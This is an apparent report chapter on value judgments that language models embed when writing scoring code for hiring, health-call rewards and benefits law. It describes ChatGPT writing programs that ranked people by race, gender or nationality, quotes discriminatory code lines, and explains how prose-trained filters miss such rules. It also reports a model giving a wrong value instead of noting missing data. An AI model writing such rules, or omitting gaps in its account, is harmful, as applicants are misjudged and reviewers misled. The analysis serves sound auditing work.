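*Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* has the most detailed measurement of the weights a model gives to people's characteristics. In it, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored freelance software developers out of ten directly, without writing a program. A weighted sum of the developers' characteristics explained 90% of the variation in the scores. Having too little experience lowered a developer's score by 2.25 points, having no track record on the platform lowered it by 1.2, and having the wrong technical skills lowered it by up to 0.7. Having a bachelor's degree instead of a master's lowered it by only 0.06.

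Most clients would probably agree with that order. But the model also deducted points from developers who charged less than the client had offered to pay. Its output for one case included the comment that a low rate "may indicate limited experience", although the profile already stated the developer's experience. A low rate could equally reflect an urgent need for work, and a client might welcome it. The penalty for having no track record resembles a harsh default for missing data, since newcomers lose more points for an empty record than for the wrong skills. It is an open question whether the same model would put these weights into a program.

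Researchers have built medical systems in which language models do write scoring rules. The programs in *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026) have the same form as the shortlisting program: they add up the weights of the conditions a patient meets and use thresholds to convert the total into a class. The system in *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) limits the language model's choices more. Its prompt for a checklist makes every rule worth one point, and the system selects the cutoff automatically. Another prompt is for checking whether a proposed rule makes clinical sense and has a physiologically reasonable threshold.

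Fixing every rule at one point is still a judgment about weights. It makes a serious warning sign count the same as a mild one so that a nurse can add up the score at the bedside. The researchers at least made that choice openly, and they give the language model figures for how well each rule separates patients with and without the condition, while no such figures support the 5 and the 10 in the shortlisting program.

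### Reward functions for health calls

Behari and colleagues show a language model turning a stated priority into numbers. ARMMAN's health workers can call only a small share of the women in its programme, so a planning system chooses whom to call. The system uses a restless multi-armed bandit, a mathematical model in which each woman's engagement can change whether or not anyone calls her. A reward function assigns points for each engaged woman, and the system directs calls to where they should add the most points. Giving one group more points per woman therefore moves its members up the call list.

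Behari and colleagues gave Gemini Pro a priority in plain English and a list of the women's characteristics. Gemini wrote candidate reward functions, the system simulated who would benefit under each, and Gemini picked the best as the starting point for another round. The researchers also wrote their own function for each of 16 requests. The table shows the points for an engaged woman in three examples.

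| Priority | Researchers' function | Gemini's final function |
|---|---|---|
| The oldest women | 2.1 for the oldest, 0.1 for others | 1.2 for the oldest, 1 for others |
| Both ends of the age range | 2.1 for the oldest and youngest, 0.1 for others | 10.1 for the oldest, 14.1 for the youngest, 0.1 for others |
| The "technically challenged" | 2.1 for women who use a husband's or family phone, 0.1 for others | 2.1 for women who use a husband's phone and have certain organizational affiliations, 0.1 for others |

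For the first priority, an engaged older woman counted 21 times as much as anyone else in the researchers' function, but only 1.2 times as much in Gemini's. The ratio in Gemini's first draft was about 1.7, so the revision moved it further from the researchers' ratio. For the second, Gemini's function gave the youngest women 40% more weight than the oldest, a preference absent from the researchers' function. For the third, Gemini added a condition about affiliations that has no obvious connection with technical difficulty.

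Behari and colleagues nevertheless report good results. On a scale where 0 is random allocation and 1 is the researchers' own function, Gemini's functions averaged 0.93, compared with 0.57 for ARMMAN's standard objective of treating all women equally. The score depends on who benefits, not on the numbers in the code, so it can be high even when the weights are very different from the researchers'. Behari and colleagues suggest that Gemini sometimes used proxies, meaning characteristics that correlate with the right ones. If so, the proxies worked in this population but might not in another.

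The scale also treats the researchers' function as the correct answer, but "prioritize older mothers" is consistent with a ratio of either 21 to 1 or 1.2 to 1. A health worker who wanted age to decide only close cases would prefer Gemini's version. Behari and colleagues observed that Gemini often spaced its weights by factors of ten, which suggests that the weights were round numbers rather than careful estimates of how much more one woman's engagement matters than another's.

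Later work tries to make the functions follow requests more closely. *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health* (2025) notes that objectives such as prioritizing older people are often ambiguous, and trains a language model to write these functions. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) applies a related method to requests such as favouring young and low-income people. Both build on direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, so whoever marks the pairs decides how much priority is enough. *VORTEX* (2025) has a language model repeatedly adjust the rewards to balance stated preferences against the task's original goal.

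Requests that name two groups leave even more to the model. *Balancing Act* (Verma, Boehmer and colleagues, 2024) shows that the word "and" has at least two reasonable translations. A model asked to prioritize low-income women and older women could multiply the two conditions, so that only women who meet both earn points and a poor young woman gets no priority. Or it could add them, so that women who meet both conditions earn two points and women who meet only one earn one.

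Verma and colleagues tested 12 such requests in simulations with 2,100 women and 210 calls at each step. With Behari and colleagues' method, the chosen function sometimes strongly favoured one of the two groups, and sometimes harmed one group even though another available function was better for both. It could also disadvantage people the request did not mention, as when a request to prioritize low-income women reduced the benefit to highly educated women.

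Asking Gemini to avoid such side effects did not work. When Verma and colleagues added an instruction to leave the distribution of benefits across other characteristics unchanged, their measure of unintended shifts fell only from 0.302 to 0.276, while the gain for the groups the request was meant to help fell from 6.8% to −0.3%.

In their own system, Gemini writes 20 candidate functions and a simulator scores each one against every goal. A formula the user has selected, rather than the language model, then picks the winner. With the same instruction about side effects, unintended shifts fell to 0.099 and the intended groups gained 15.4%. These results come from simulations, and the researchers had to invent much of the data on how women respond to calls, because real calls were too rare to measure their effect well.

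The formula makes the value judgment explicit. Suppose one candidate function improves outcomes for low-income women by 30% and for older women by 2%, while another improves both by 12%. A utilitarian formula adds the gains, so the first function scores higher (32 against 24). An egalitarian formula counts only the smallest gain, so the second scores higher (12 against 2). Under Behari and colleagues' method, Gemini chooses the function itself, and the health worker who typed the request may never learn that there was a choice.

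## Judgments made when written policy is turned into code

A health worker who asks a model to "prioritize older mothers" lets it decide nearly everything, whereas a benefits agency seems to leave it nothing to decide, because legislators have already settled who qualifies and the model only has to translate their text into code. This translation is called rules as code. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the practice began in New Zealand in 2018, Denmark has required new laws to be "digital-ready" since that year, and France's tax administration has coded parts of its tax law in Catala, a programming language for statutes. Most projects are still pilots, and they concentrate on precise rules such as benefit eligibility.

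Even laws that look precise contain gaps, some of them deliberate. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that vague wording helps a bill pass, because each legislator can read it the way they prefer. Agencies then narrow the wording through regulations and guidance. Whoever writes the code has to fill the gaps that remain.

### One clause, two programs

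Suppose a food-aid law contains this invented clause:

> People who live together and customarily buy food together are one household. A household qualifies if its monthly income is no more than $1,500 for one person or $2,000 for two.

A program can't apply "customarily" until someone defines it. "More than half the time" is a reasonable definition, and this function applies it to shopping trips:

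```python
def qualifies(applicant, roommate):
    together = applicant["shared_trips"] > applicant["trips"] / 2
    if together:
        return applicant["income"] + roommate["income"] <= 2000
    return applicant["income"] <= 1500
```

A second program differs only in its second line, which counts money:

```python
    together = applicant["shared_spending"] > applicant["spending"] / 2
```

Two roommates shop together every Saturday, and one of them, the applicant, also buys milk and bread alone twice a week. Over four weeks, the shared trips make up 4 of the applicant's 12 trips but $240 of the $300 the applicant spends. The first program treats the roommates as two households, and the second treats them as one.

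| Monthly income | Counting trips | Counting spending |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant $1,400, roommate $1,900 | qualifies | does not qualify |
| Applicant $1,600, roommate nothing | does not qualify | qualifies |

Both programs are defensible. "Customarily" refers to habits, which supports counting trips, but people are likely grouped into households because they share the cost of food, which supports counting money. Neither program is always more generous, so a rule to choose the more generous reading wouldn't decide between them.

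The clause also doesn't cover roommates who have just moved in together and haven't bought any food yet. In that case, both programs test whether 0 is greater than 0, which is false, so they treat the roommates as separate households. If the programmer had typed `>=` instead of `>`, the roommates would be one household.

Exceptions also need an order of priority. Suppose the law adds that parents and their children under 22 always form one household if they live together, and that a disabled person may always apply alone. A disabled 20-year-old who lives with their parents meets both conditions, so the result depends on which rule the program gives priority. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) explains that Catala requires the programmer to state that priority explicitly before the program runs. Language models don't reliably do this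 unprompted. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), a model translated traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. The generated rules captured many "unless" exceptions but did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules should take priority.

Human experts also translate the same law differently. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders independently encoded provisions of the Australian Copyright Act. None of their rules matched exactly, and only about 3% matched in meaning. A provision can be divided into rules in many ways, so programs with different rules can still decide cases the same way. A model's translation therefore can't be marked wrong just because it differs from one expert's.

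### Colorado's incorrect rules

Human programmers made serious errors in translating policy into code long before language models could write code. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) examined the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in September 2004 to decide claims for food stamps, welfare payments and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. State programmers wrote the policy into decision tables, and a contractor, EDS, built the software that applied them.

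By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorized. Another stopped food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. Some rules gave benefits to ineligible people, such as food stamps to college students who did not work the required 20 hours a week.

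Colorado's benefits system made hundreds of thousands of incorrect decisions and benefit calculations. The state's error rate for food stamps was about 2.9% before the system launched and 7.4% in 2005, when the national rate was 5.5%. State auditors found at least one error in 72% of a sample of food stamp applications. Citron attributes many, but not all, of these errors to incorrect rules, and says that people who lost benefits couldn't readily tell whether a wrong rule or a wrong fact was the cause.

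Citron attributes wrong rules in benefits systems to programmers' lack of policy knowledge and their preference for yes-or-no questions, which are easy to code. Federal law limited unemployed, childless adults to three months of food stamps, with six exceptions that referred to other exceptions, which referred to still others. A programmer might be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. *The Automated Administrative State* (2020) concludes that wrong rules got into such systems more often through mistakes or inattention.

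Human review did not prevent the errors. Caseworkers finalized the decisions, but Citron cites research showing that people tend to trust a computer's answer even when they suspect a malfunction. When caseworkers noticed a bad rule, they sometimes entered fictitious data to get around it, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. The state took about two years to fix the rule for cancer patients, although newspapers had reported the problem.

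### Four experiments with benefits manuals

In the summer of 2024, two groups at Georgetown University ran the Policy2Code Prototyping Challenge to test whether generative AI could help turn written policy into code. Twelve teams presented their results that September, according to the Beeck Center's *The Digital Benefits Network Showcases Twelve Generative AI Experiments for Benefits Policy*. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, published in March 2025, reports Georgetown's own experiments, which covered Medicaid and SNAP (formerly food stamps) in seven states.

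| Task | Models | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about eligibility | ChatGPT (GPT-3.5), Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o | Relevant answers, but only 40% for completeness when asked for all the criteria |
| Summarize official policy documents | GPT-4o | Generally accurate, but often incomplete |
| Fill in a template of rules | GPT-4o | 0% accuracy on income and asset limits without policy documents, nearly all rules correct with them |
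| Write a program for one SNAP rule | GPT-4o | Partly correct at best |

The researchers first asked GPT-4o to find the rules in policy documents by itself, but small changes to the prompt produced very different output. They then wrote a template by hand, listing the rules to look for, and had the model fill in the values for SNAP in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. Without documents, it got the income and asset limits wrong in all three states but did well on rules that vary little between states, such as work requirements. After the researchers added a search of official documents, errors remained in Georgia's certification period (how long an approval lasts), Pennsylvania's deductions and Texas's monthly allotment. The Georgia passage was missing from the document collection, and the model gave a wrong value instead of reporting the gap.

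This is good evidence that documents help a model get the numbers right, but not evidence about judgment, because the people who wrote the template had already decided which rules to include.

For the last task, GPT-4o wrote a Python program to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia must register for work. All three versions started from an extract of the state manual that contained everything necessary:

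- A short prompt produced a program that could crash on applicants aged 16 or 17, because it checked a `school_status` variable that it had never asked for.
- A prompt with eight detailed steps gave the best program. It was partly correct, with thresholds written directly into the code, where someone must edit them whenever the policy changes.
- A chain of prompts, from summary to pseudocode (an outline of the program's logic) to Python, lost details at each stage. The pseudocode exempted every caretaker without checking whether they cared for an incapacitated person or a child under six. The final program did not run.

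The caretaker error is more worrying than the crashes, which are obvious, because a program that exempts too many people can run for years unnoticed. The most successful prompt also left a judgment to the model by telling GPT-4o to choose default values for optional inputs and explain their implications. Asking for the explanation was sensible because it gives a reviewer something to question.

The last experiment was small. The researchers examined one program per prompt by hand, without test cases from policy experts, and found it hard to tell whether an error came from misreading the policy or from bad coding.

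### Newer models and a disputed clause

Models newer than GPT-4o translate rules much more accurately. In *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (2025), smaller models solved at most a handful of tax cases when they had to turn the rules and facts into a logic program without examples, but this was the most successful method for OpenAI's o3.

The best recent evidence concerns companies, though the rules have the same form as rules about people. For *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records*, Bae (2026) had four models write Python functions that decide whether a Korean company counts as a small or medium enterprise, a status that brings tax and other benefits. Bae compared their output with a hand-written version of the law and with the status that companies had disclosed in 10,901 annual reports. When given exactly the right provisions, Google's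 Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote functions that agreed with Bae's version in 98.9% of cases and with the companies' reports in 89.0%. Bae's version agreed with the reports in 89.1%, so by that measure the model translated the law about as well as Bae did.

In a sample of the cases where Bae's version and the reports disagreed, about a third pointed to requirements on a company's independence from larger business groups, which Bae's version leaves out. Even with the right provisions, Gemini's functions did worse on companies covered by a transitional clause, agreeing with those companies' reports for 2015 to 2018 in 82.2% of cases. Korea changed its size limits in 2015 and let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until March 2018. At the time, companies that outgrew the limits normally got a three-year grace period, but the clause says that these companies "shall not be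 deemed SMEs" under that provision. This could exclude them from the grace period only while the transitional protection lasts, or permanently. A company that was still too large in April 2018 would keep its status for three more years under the first reading and lose it at once under the second.

Reading the clause as a permanent ban or as a temporary one leads to different results for 189 of the annual reports. Companies' statements match the permanent reading in 130 of them and the temporary reading in 59. A practising lawyer also favoured the permanent reading, but Bae found no court or ministry decision on the point. The reports are evidence of how companies applied the clause, but only a court could decide what it means.

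Bae's automatic checks for repairing generated code assume the permanent ban. A function that followed the other reading would fail them, and the model would have to change it to pass. Any agency that tests generated code against its own staff's answers could likewise settle a legal question without noticing. Testing against one person's reading can also exaggerate improvements. Giving Gemini a fuller selection of the law raised its agreement with Bae's version by 2.1 percentage points, but its agreement with the companies' reports by only 0.6.

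### Mistake or value choice

Code that translates a law is mistaken if no reasonable reading of the law supports it. If the law supports several readings, choosing one is a value judgment, at least when the readings treat people differently.

In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (Vernie and Grabmair, 2026), nine models turned ten provisions of EU law into decision trees. Software called a solver then searched through combinations of conditions for cases where two trees gave different results. Among pairs of trees with enough in common to compare, about half differed on at least one case.

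One provision, from the EU's AI Act, bans some systems that use biometric data, such as facial geometry, to infer a person's race. For a system marketed to police forces, four of eight models treated law enforcement as an exception in its own right, while the other four applied the exception only if the data had been lawfully acquired. Legal commentators disagree about the same wording, so choosing an interpretation is a value judgment, and it affects whether police may use software that sorts people by race.

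In the other example, Kimi K2.5 made a mistake. Under EU consumer law, a contract term counts as "not individually negotiated" if the supplier drafted it in advance or can't prove that it was negotiated. Kimi K2.5's tree required both conditions, so it accepted a gym's €500 cap on liability for injuries. A manager had made up the cap on the spot and couldn't show that the customer had negotiated it.

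Other cases are harder to classify. A programmer may code the three-month food stamp limit without its exceptions because they don't know the exceptions exist. Another may write the same program but leave the exceptions out knowingly to keep it simple, which amounts to deciding that the people they protect matter less than simple code. A reviewer can't usefully ask what a language model intended, so the only workable test is whether the policy's text supports the coded rule.

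In 2005, Florida's online benefits form had no option for a relative, such as a grandparent, to apply on a child's behalf. State law allowed such applications, and there was no other way to apply, so the form unlawfully excluded these applicants. Someone could cause this error by forgetting to include relatives in the list of options, without writing any rule that made them ineligible.

The two problems need different people to fix them. A programmer with the manual can correct the caretaker rule. But the manual doesn't specify whether to count trips or spending, and Citron argues that code writers have no delegated authority to make policy.

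### Ambiguity that officials used to resolve out of sight

Supporters of executable rules can reply that somebody always had to decide what "customarily" means. Citron cites research by Evelyn Brodkin on frontline officials who make their own "street-level" policies when the official ones are ambiguous or contradictory. One caseworker might count trips and another spending, and applicants would have no way to find out which measure their caseworker used. Code at least puts the choice in writing. *Legal Requirements Translation from Law* (2025) argues that lawyers and compliance officers can inspect and test provisions written in Python. *Using generative AI to transform policy into code* (2024) describes how the contractor Ad Hoc, in the Policy2Code challenge, had models write rules in an intermediate language that policy experts could check.

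Software can also use encoded rules to check officials' decisions. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) encodes California's food-aid rules so that software can test whether the reasons in an agency's decision notices comply with them.

This argument supports publishing the code more than it supports having a model write it. Digital Government Hub reports that no US government agency makes its eligibility code open source, so applicants can't read the code that excludes them. A model may also give one reading of a policy without mentioning that there were others, a problem that *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes in judges' use of chatbots to interpret legal terms. The program then applies that reading to every applicant, not just those assigned to one caseworker. *Evaluation as Due Process*, by Ho, Martin and colleagues, quotes a state agency's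 claim that its AI system "taught itself all of the [state's] eligibility rules". An agency that relies on such a system may not know which readings it has adopted.

Models are better at exposing ambiguity when an agency asks for several translations and compares them. All of Vernie and Grabmair's experiments used about five million tokens, so cost is not much of an obstacle. Comparing the two household programs would identify the Saturday shoppers, and an official with authority to define "customarily" could then do so openly. But a comparison can't reveal an error that every version shares. In the contract example, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1 gave different results for the gym, but both wrongly treated the test for terms drafted in advance as a complete definition of "not individually negotiated".

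## Why safeguards built for prose miss rules in code

In December 2022, days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Berkeley language researcher Steven Piantadosi asked it for a Python function to decide whether someone would make a good scientist based on their race and gender. *OpenAI Chatbot Spits Out Biased Musings, Despite Guardrails* (Alba, 2022) reports that the function accepted only white or Asian men, while The Story Exchange reports that it accepted only white men. OpenAI had already tried to make ChatGPT decline inappropriate requests, and it refused to praise Nazi ideology.

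Piantadosi posted the result on Twitter with several others. The Intercept (2022) describes one in which ChatGPT wrote a program to decide whether a person should be tortured, and the program returned yes for anyone from North Korea, Syria or Iran. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested that users give such answers a "thumbs down". OpenAI then changed ChatGPT to decline the request about scientists. Piantadosi told Alba that the company should examine its training data and goals instead of relying on users to report problems.

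These examples are weak evidence about ordinary programming, because Piantadosi's request about scientists named race and gender. ChatGPT chose which groups to favour but did not introduce the attributes. The Intercept's reporter came closer to the problem of unrequested judgments by asking which air travellers present a security risk, without mentioning nationality. ChatGPT outlined a score that rose if the traveller was Syrian, Iraqi, Afghan or North Korean, though it sometimes refused to write such a program, saying it would be discriminatory.

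OpenAI had described the underlying problem a year earlier. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), its paper on Codex, reported that the model could produce racist comments in code, and also code whose structure reflected stereotypes about gender, race and class. A filter that reads for offensive language might catch the comments, but the structure is harder to catch. The argument runs as follows:

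1. Safety training and content filters learn mainly from offensive or biased sentences.
2. Neutral words can express a discriminatory rule.
3. The rule's effect appears only when the program runs on people.
4. A check on wording will therefore let the rule through.

### What the safeguards learn from

Safety training adjusts the language model itself, so that it refuses some requests and avoids some answers. A content filter, or guard model, is a separate model that reads the conversation. *DyMT-ESB* (2026), a study of bias in long conversations, uses Google's ShieldGemma as a filter. ShieldGemma gives the user's message and the answer each a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers treat the conversation as blocked from that point on if either score is 0.5 or more. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), a report from a meeting on openness and AI safety, describes such filters as widespread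 in chat applications.

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models with four filters that developers use to clean training data. The guard models' verdicts correlated with those of a list of banned words, but each model also marked as unsafe between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that none of the four filters had flagged (3,921 to 10,800 sentences). About two thirds of Llama Guard's verdicts on these sentences concerned intellectual property or privacy. Qwen3Guard's most common categories were non-violent illegal acts, politically sensitive topics, sexual content and unethical acts. A rule in code that deducts five points for a career gap would fit one of these categories only if it counted as an unethical act.

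That audit tested the guard models on sentences, so it can't show how they would treat a program. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of research on code models, concludes that safety training on conversations does not reliably transfer to writing code. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also says that safety training often fails in code completion, but it is referring to "novel or obfuscated inputs". A manager who asks for a shortlisting function isn't obscuring anything, so the paper supports the first premise less than it appears to.

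Researchers' tests used to have the same gap. Liu and colleagues had to train a new classifier for their 2023 study because earlier bias classifiers were designed for ordinary language. They also pointed out that the problems in HumanEval, a standard test of coding ability, are about things like strings and lists and almost never mention people. A company could therefore have run the usual bias and coding tests without seeing its model write a rule about a person.

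The first premise is well supported for the filters that researchers can examine. It is less certain for the newest commercial models, because outsiders can't inspect the examples in their safety training.

### Rules in neutral words

The second premise is true, but how much it matters depends on the kind of rule. The table compares four lines from earlier examples with a fifth that checks the shortlisting pipeline for bias.

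| Line of code | Loaded word | Protected attribute | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| `def find_disgusting_people(people, ethnicity):` | yes | yes | Invites the model to insult an ethnic group |
| `if a.get("age", 0) > 50: score -= 3` | no | yes | Applicants over 50 lose three points |
| `features = ["years", "degree", "career_gap", "sex"]` | no | yes | Depends on past hiring decisions |
| `if not a.get("career_gap"): score += 5` | no | no | Applicants with a gap miss out on five points |
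| `new.groupby("sex")["score"].mean()` | no | yes | None, because it only compares average scores |

A filter that looks for loaded words would catch only the first line. A search for protected attributes would also find the age rule and the sex column, but it would miss the career-gap rule and flag the harmless last line. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* warns that safety classifiers often over-trigger on content related to marginalized groups. A filter with that fault could interrupt a developer who was checking for discrimination and still miss the rule that caused it.

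Blocking is also the wrong remedy for most generated decision code. Asking for a shortlisting function is legitimate, and most lines in the answer may be fine. The employer needs to know about the career-gap rule so they can change or remove it, but a filter that can only allow or block the whole answer can't point it out.

### Effects that a reader can and can't see

The third premise is too strong as stated. Anyone who reads the age rule can see, without running the program, that applicants over 50 lose three points. Sun and colleagues contrast biased prose with bias in a program's logic and decision rules, but that logic is also text, and a careful reader can follow it.

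Running the program on people makes a rule's meaning more obvious. In The Intercept's experiment, ChatGPT applied its own risk score to two invented travellers. "John Smith", a 25-year-old American who had visited Syria and Iraq, scored 3. "Ali Mohammad", aged 35, scored 4 because he was a Syrian national. But Hannah Bloch-Wehba, a law professor, told the reporter that automation gives such decisions a "veneer of objectivity", so people may accept a program's decision that they would question if a human official made it.

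The premise holds fully for machine learning pipelines and for the disparate impact of the career-gap rule. No reader could work out a pipeline's weights or the rule's impact from the code alone, because the weights depend on past records and the impact depends on who applies.

A check on wording will miss harmful proxies, weights and cutoffs, because nothing in their wording is objectionable. It may catch a rule that names a protected group, depending on whether its training included such rules. None of these studies measured how often it does. A direct test would give guard models a set of functions that the counterfactual test has found biased, along with corrected versions, and count how many of each they flag.

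### Bias that changes with the task

*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety training changes a model's answers to familiar questions but not its underlying associations. If so, the training may not reduce bias in code. The study tested seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of Grok 4.1, with about 45,000 prompts on nine kinds of bias, such as gender, race, religion and caste. Its seven tasks ranged from explicit to implicit. An explicit prompt might ask whether a man or a woman should lead a team, while an implicit one might leave a blank in a sentence about a natural leader and ask which group fits.

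In one example about caste in India, a model refuses to say whether a Brahmin or a Chamar (a member of a historically oppressed caste) should lead a temple committee. But when the same model has to complete a sentence about a person whom others considered "pure and sacred", it picks the Brahmin.

Kumar and colleagues measure how often models refuse, and how often the answers they do give match a stereotype. They call the second figure the stereotype score. A score of 0.5 means no overall preference, and 1 means that every answer is stereotyped. These are the averages for three of the tasks:

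| Task | Type | Prompts refused | Stereotype score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose between two groups for a role or resource | explicit | 16.1% | 0.980 |
| Judge which of two scenarios is more plausible | explicit | not reported separately | 0.537 |
| Complete a sentence about a member of a group | implicit | 9.7% | 0.815 |

These results only partly support the paper's main claim that models counter stereotypes on explicit tasks and reproduce them on implicit ones. When models agreed to choose between two groups, they gave the stereotyped answer 98% of the time, more often than when they completed sentences. Even if every refusal counts as an unbiased answer, roughly 82% of answers to the choice task were stereotyped, compared with 74% for sentence completion. The paper's sharpest example also contradicts this claim, since GPT-5.4-mini scored 1.00 when choosing between groups and 0.574 when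 completing sentences.

The plausibility task fits the claim better. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.156 on it, so it usually went against the stereotype, and across all models 39.4% of responses included a warning about the question. The two versions of Grok 4.1 rarely refused and averaged above 0.82 across the tasks.

The study suggests that a model's measured bias depends heavily on the form of the task, though not always in the same direction. A good result on a prose test is therefore poor evidence about how the same model will write a scoring function, but this is an inference, because the study included no coding tasks. Its researchers also work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI safety products and has a commercial interest in showing that existing safety training falls short.

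Another of their results may be more relevant to code. In the fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 13.6% of prompts that attached a negative description to a racial group, but only 3.4% of those with a positive description. For caste, the figures were 8.7% and 1.0%. Insulting one group and complimenting another can do different kinds of harm in prose, but can be the same rule in a scoring program. Adding five points for men with a cutoff of 25 passes the same people as deducting five points from women with a cutoff of 20. A safeguard that reacted only to the deduction would treat two identical policies differently. The shortlisting program also presents its career-gap rule as a bonus for applicants without a gap.

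Kumar and colleagues found more stereotyping in areas with fewer published benchmarks. Caste, with one benchmark, had an average score of 0.727, compared with 0.606 for race, which had seven. The pattern is loose, since geographic bias, with one benchmark, and gender bias, with eight, had almost the same score (0.650 and 0.654). But it fits the finding that models leave race out of explicit rules more often than less closely watched attributes. Kumar and colleagues tested nine kinds of bias, but not age, the attribute that persists most in generated rules.

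### Recognizing a protected attribute and leaving it out

Models might include protected attributes in pipelines because they fail to detect them there. Bui and colleagues tested this with 560 generated programs, half of them pipelines and half conditional statements. In each half, 140 programs used at least two sensitive attributes and 140 used none. They had nine models classify each program by whether it used a sensitive attribute in its decision. They tried a plain instruction, one that defined sensitive attributes, and one that also gave race, age and sex as examples.

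The models were about equally good at spotting sensitive attributes in pipelines and in conditional statements, with accuracy differing by less than 1.2 percentage points on average. Yet they had included those attributes far more often in pipelines. Bui and colleagues found 46 combinations of model, dataset and attribute in which the model had seemed unbiased, with no detectable use of the attribute, and 42 of them involved conditional statements.

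The experiment by Bui and colleagues supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that models write biased pipelines "despite demonstrating awareness" of the attributes. To get code without sensitive attributes, they removed those attributes from the requests, so the words "race" and "sex" would hardly ever appear in that code. A model could do well by looking for those words, without understanding why using those attributes might be unfair.

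Even so, the result rules out the simplest explanation, that models can't find a protected attribute in a pipeline. They could find it when a prompt asked them to look, but the original requests didn't ask. Safety training would close this gap if it made models check for protected attributes whenever a program judges people, but these models' training evidently didn't.

### Whether users notice

If the model and the filter both let a rule through, the user is the last safeguard. *Biased or Personalized?* (Entezami and Endres, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on what users notice, though it examines whether the age and gender of the person requesting a website affect the code, not whether the code judges people.

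The researchers first had GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 build 800 websites for 20 invented users, giving only each user's name and age along with the task. Some differences were visible on the page. Among 120 personal websites they examined closely, woodworking appeared as a skill only for older men, and knitting and crochet only for older women. Others were in the code. GPT-4.1's personal websites averaged 137.5 lines for older users and 165.1 for younger ones, and DeepSeek's online shops averaged 5.45 files for men and 4.31 for women.

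Twenty people then built personal websites with their own ChatGPT accounts. Thirteen of them said in interviews that ChatGPT had tailored its answers to them, and all 13 gave examples of content, such as details from their CVs. Nobody mentioned the design of the site or the structure of the code.

Entezami and Endres suggest that people have more trouble recognizing bias in structure than in content. That is plausible, but each participant saw only their own website and so couldn't tell that another user would have received more files. The researchers also had no second version of each participant's site to show that ChatGPT had tailored its structure. The study therefore shows that participants didn't mention structural differences, but not that they overlooked differences they could have seen.

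An employer with a shortlisting program is in a similar position. They see one program and one list of names, and the list doesn't show who a different rule would have selected. Planning ahead seemed to help the participants make their own choices. Seven of the ten who began without a plan kept ChatGPT's initial layout, while six of the ten who first spent seven minutes sketching on paper built websites with several pages. An employer who wrote down what should count before requesting the program would have something to compare it with.

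### Objections from newer and more capable models

One objection is that safety training already affects code. OpenAI's change to ChatGPT after Piantadosi's thread applied to a request for a program, and GPT-4o later left race out of its hiring functions even when the example in the prompt awarded points for it. Both results would be hard to explain if safety training affected only prose.

The objection shows that prose safeguards can work on code, but not that they work reliably. Models that leave race out of an if-rule often include it in a pipeline, and age remains common in both. Race is also the easiest case, because the attribute is familiar and the code names it. A model could learn never to write "race" in a hiring program and still write a rule that penalizes career gaps.

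A second objection is that anyone can ask a capable model to review the code. Bui and colleagues compared how well five models found sensitive attributes in generated programs, and each was right at least 92% of the time. They propose an automatic check that warns users about sensitive attributes in a program before they use it, so that users can tell the model which ones to leave out. When the researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B such an instruction, its use of sensitive attributes in pipelines fell from 89.1% to 4.2%.

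This is a good answer for rules that name a protected attribute, and it shows that the problem lies more in how people use models than in what models can read. But a reviewer who is asked only whether the shortlisting program uses a protected attribute will correctly say no. A better request would be to list every fact about an applicant that changes the score, and by how much. The list would include the five points for having no career gap, and the employer could decide whether to keep them.

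## Whether reasoning and fairness instructions reduce bias

A developer who wants to keep unfair rules out of a program can tell the model to avoid bias, or to think step by step before writing code. Many newer models think step by step by default, writing a reasoning trace (intermediate text that works through the task) before the program. Working through a job's requirements could help a model identify that age isn't one of them.

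Two studies from 2026 seem to have conflicting results on whether reasoning reduces bias. In one, asking models to think step by step about fairness made two of the four models write biased programs more often. In the other, reasoning cut the average bias rate by more than a third.

### Two opposite results

Rabbi and colleagues added two sentences before each of their 343 tasks: "Let's think step by step. Consider the condition carefully to ensure fairness." Another version also told the model that it was "a fair and impartial code developer". The table shows the CBS for each version.

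| Model | No instruction | Step by step | Step by step, with the role |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.58% | 72.65% | 68.66% |
| CodeChat-bison | 40.06% | 55.51% | 49.10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36.33% | 36.65% | 48.78% |
| CodeLlama-70B | 28.34% | 25.72% | 25.13% |

The step-by-step prompt raised bias on all seven attributes in GPT-3.5-turbo and CodeChat-bison. CodeLlama's small improvement with that prompt was not statistically significant. The 36.65% for Claude 3 Haiku is probably a copying error, because it and the seven per-attribute figures match those the paper reports elsewhere for Claude with no instruction, and the Pass@attribute next to them matches GPT-3.5's. The effect of the step-by-step prompt on Claude is therefore unknown, although adding the role clearly made its code worse.

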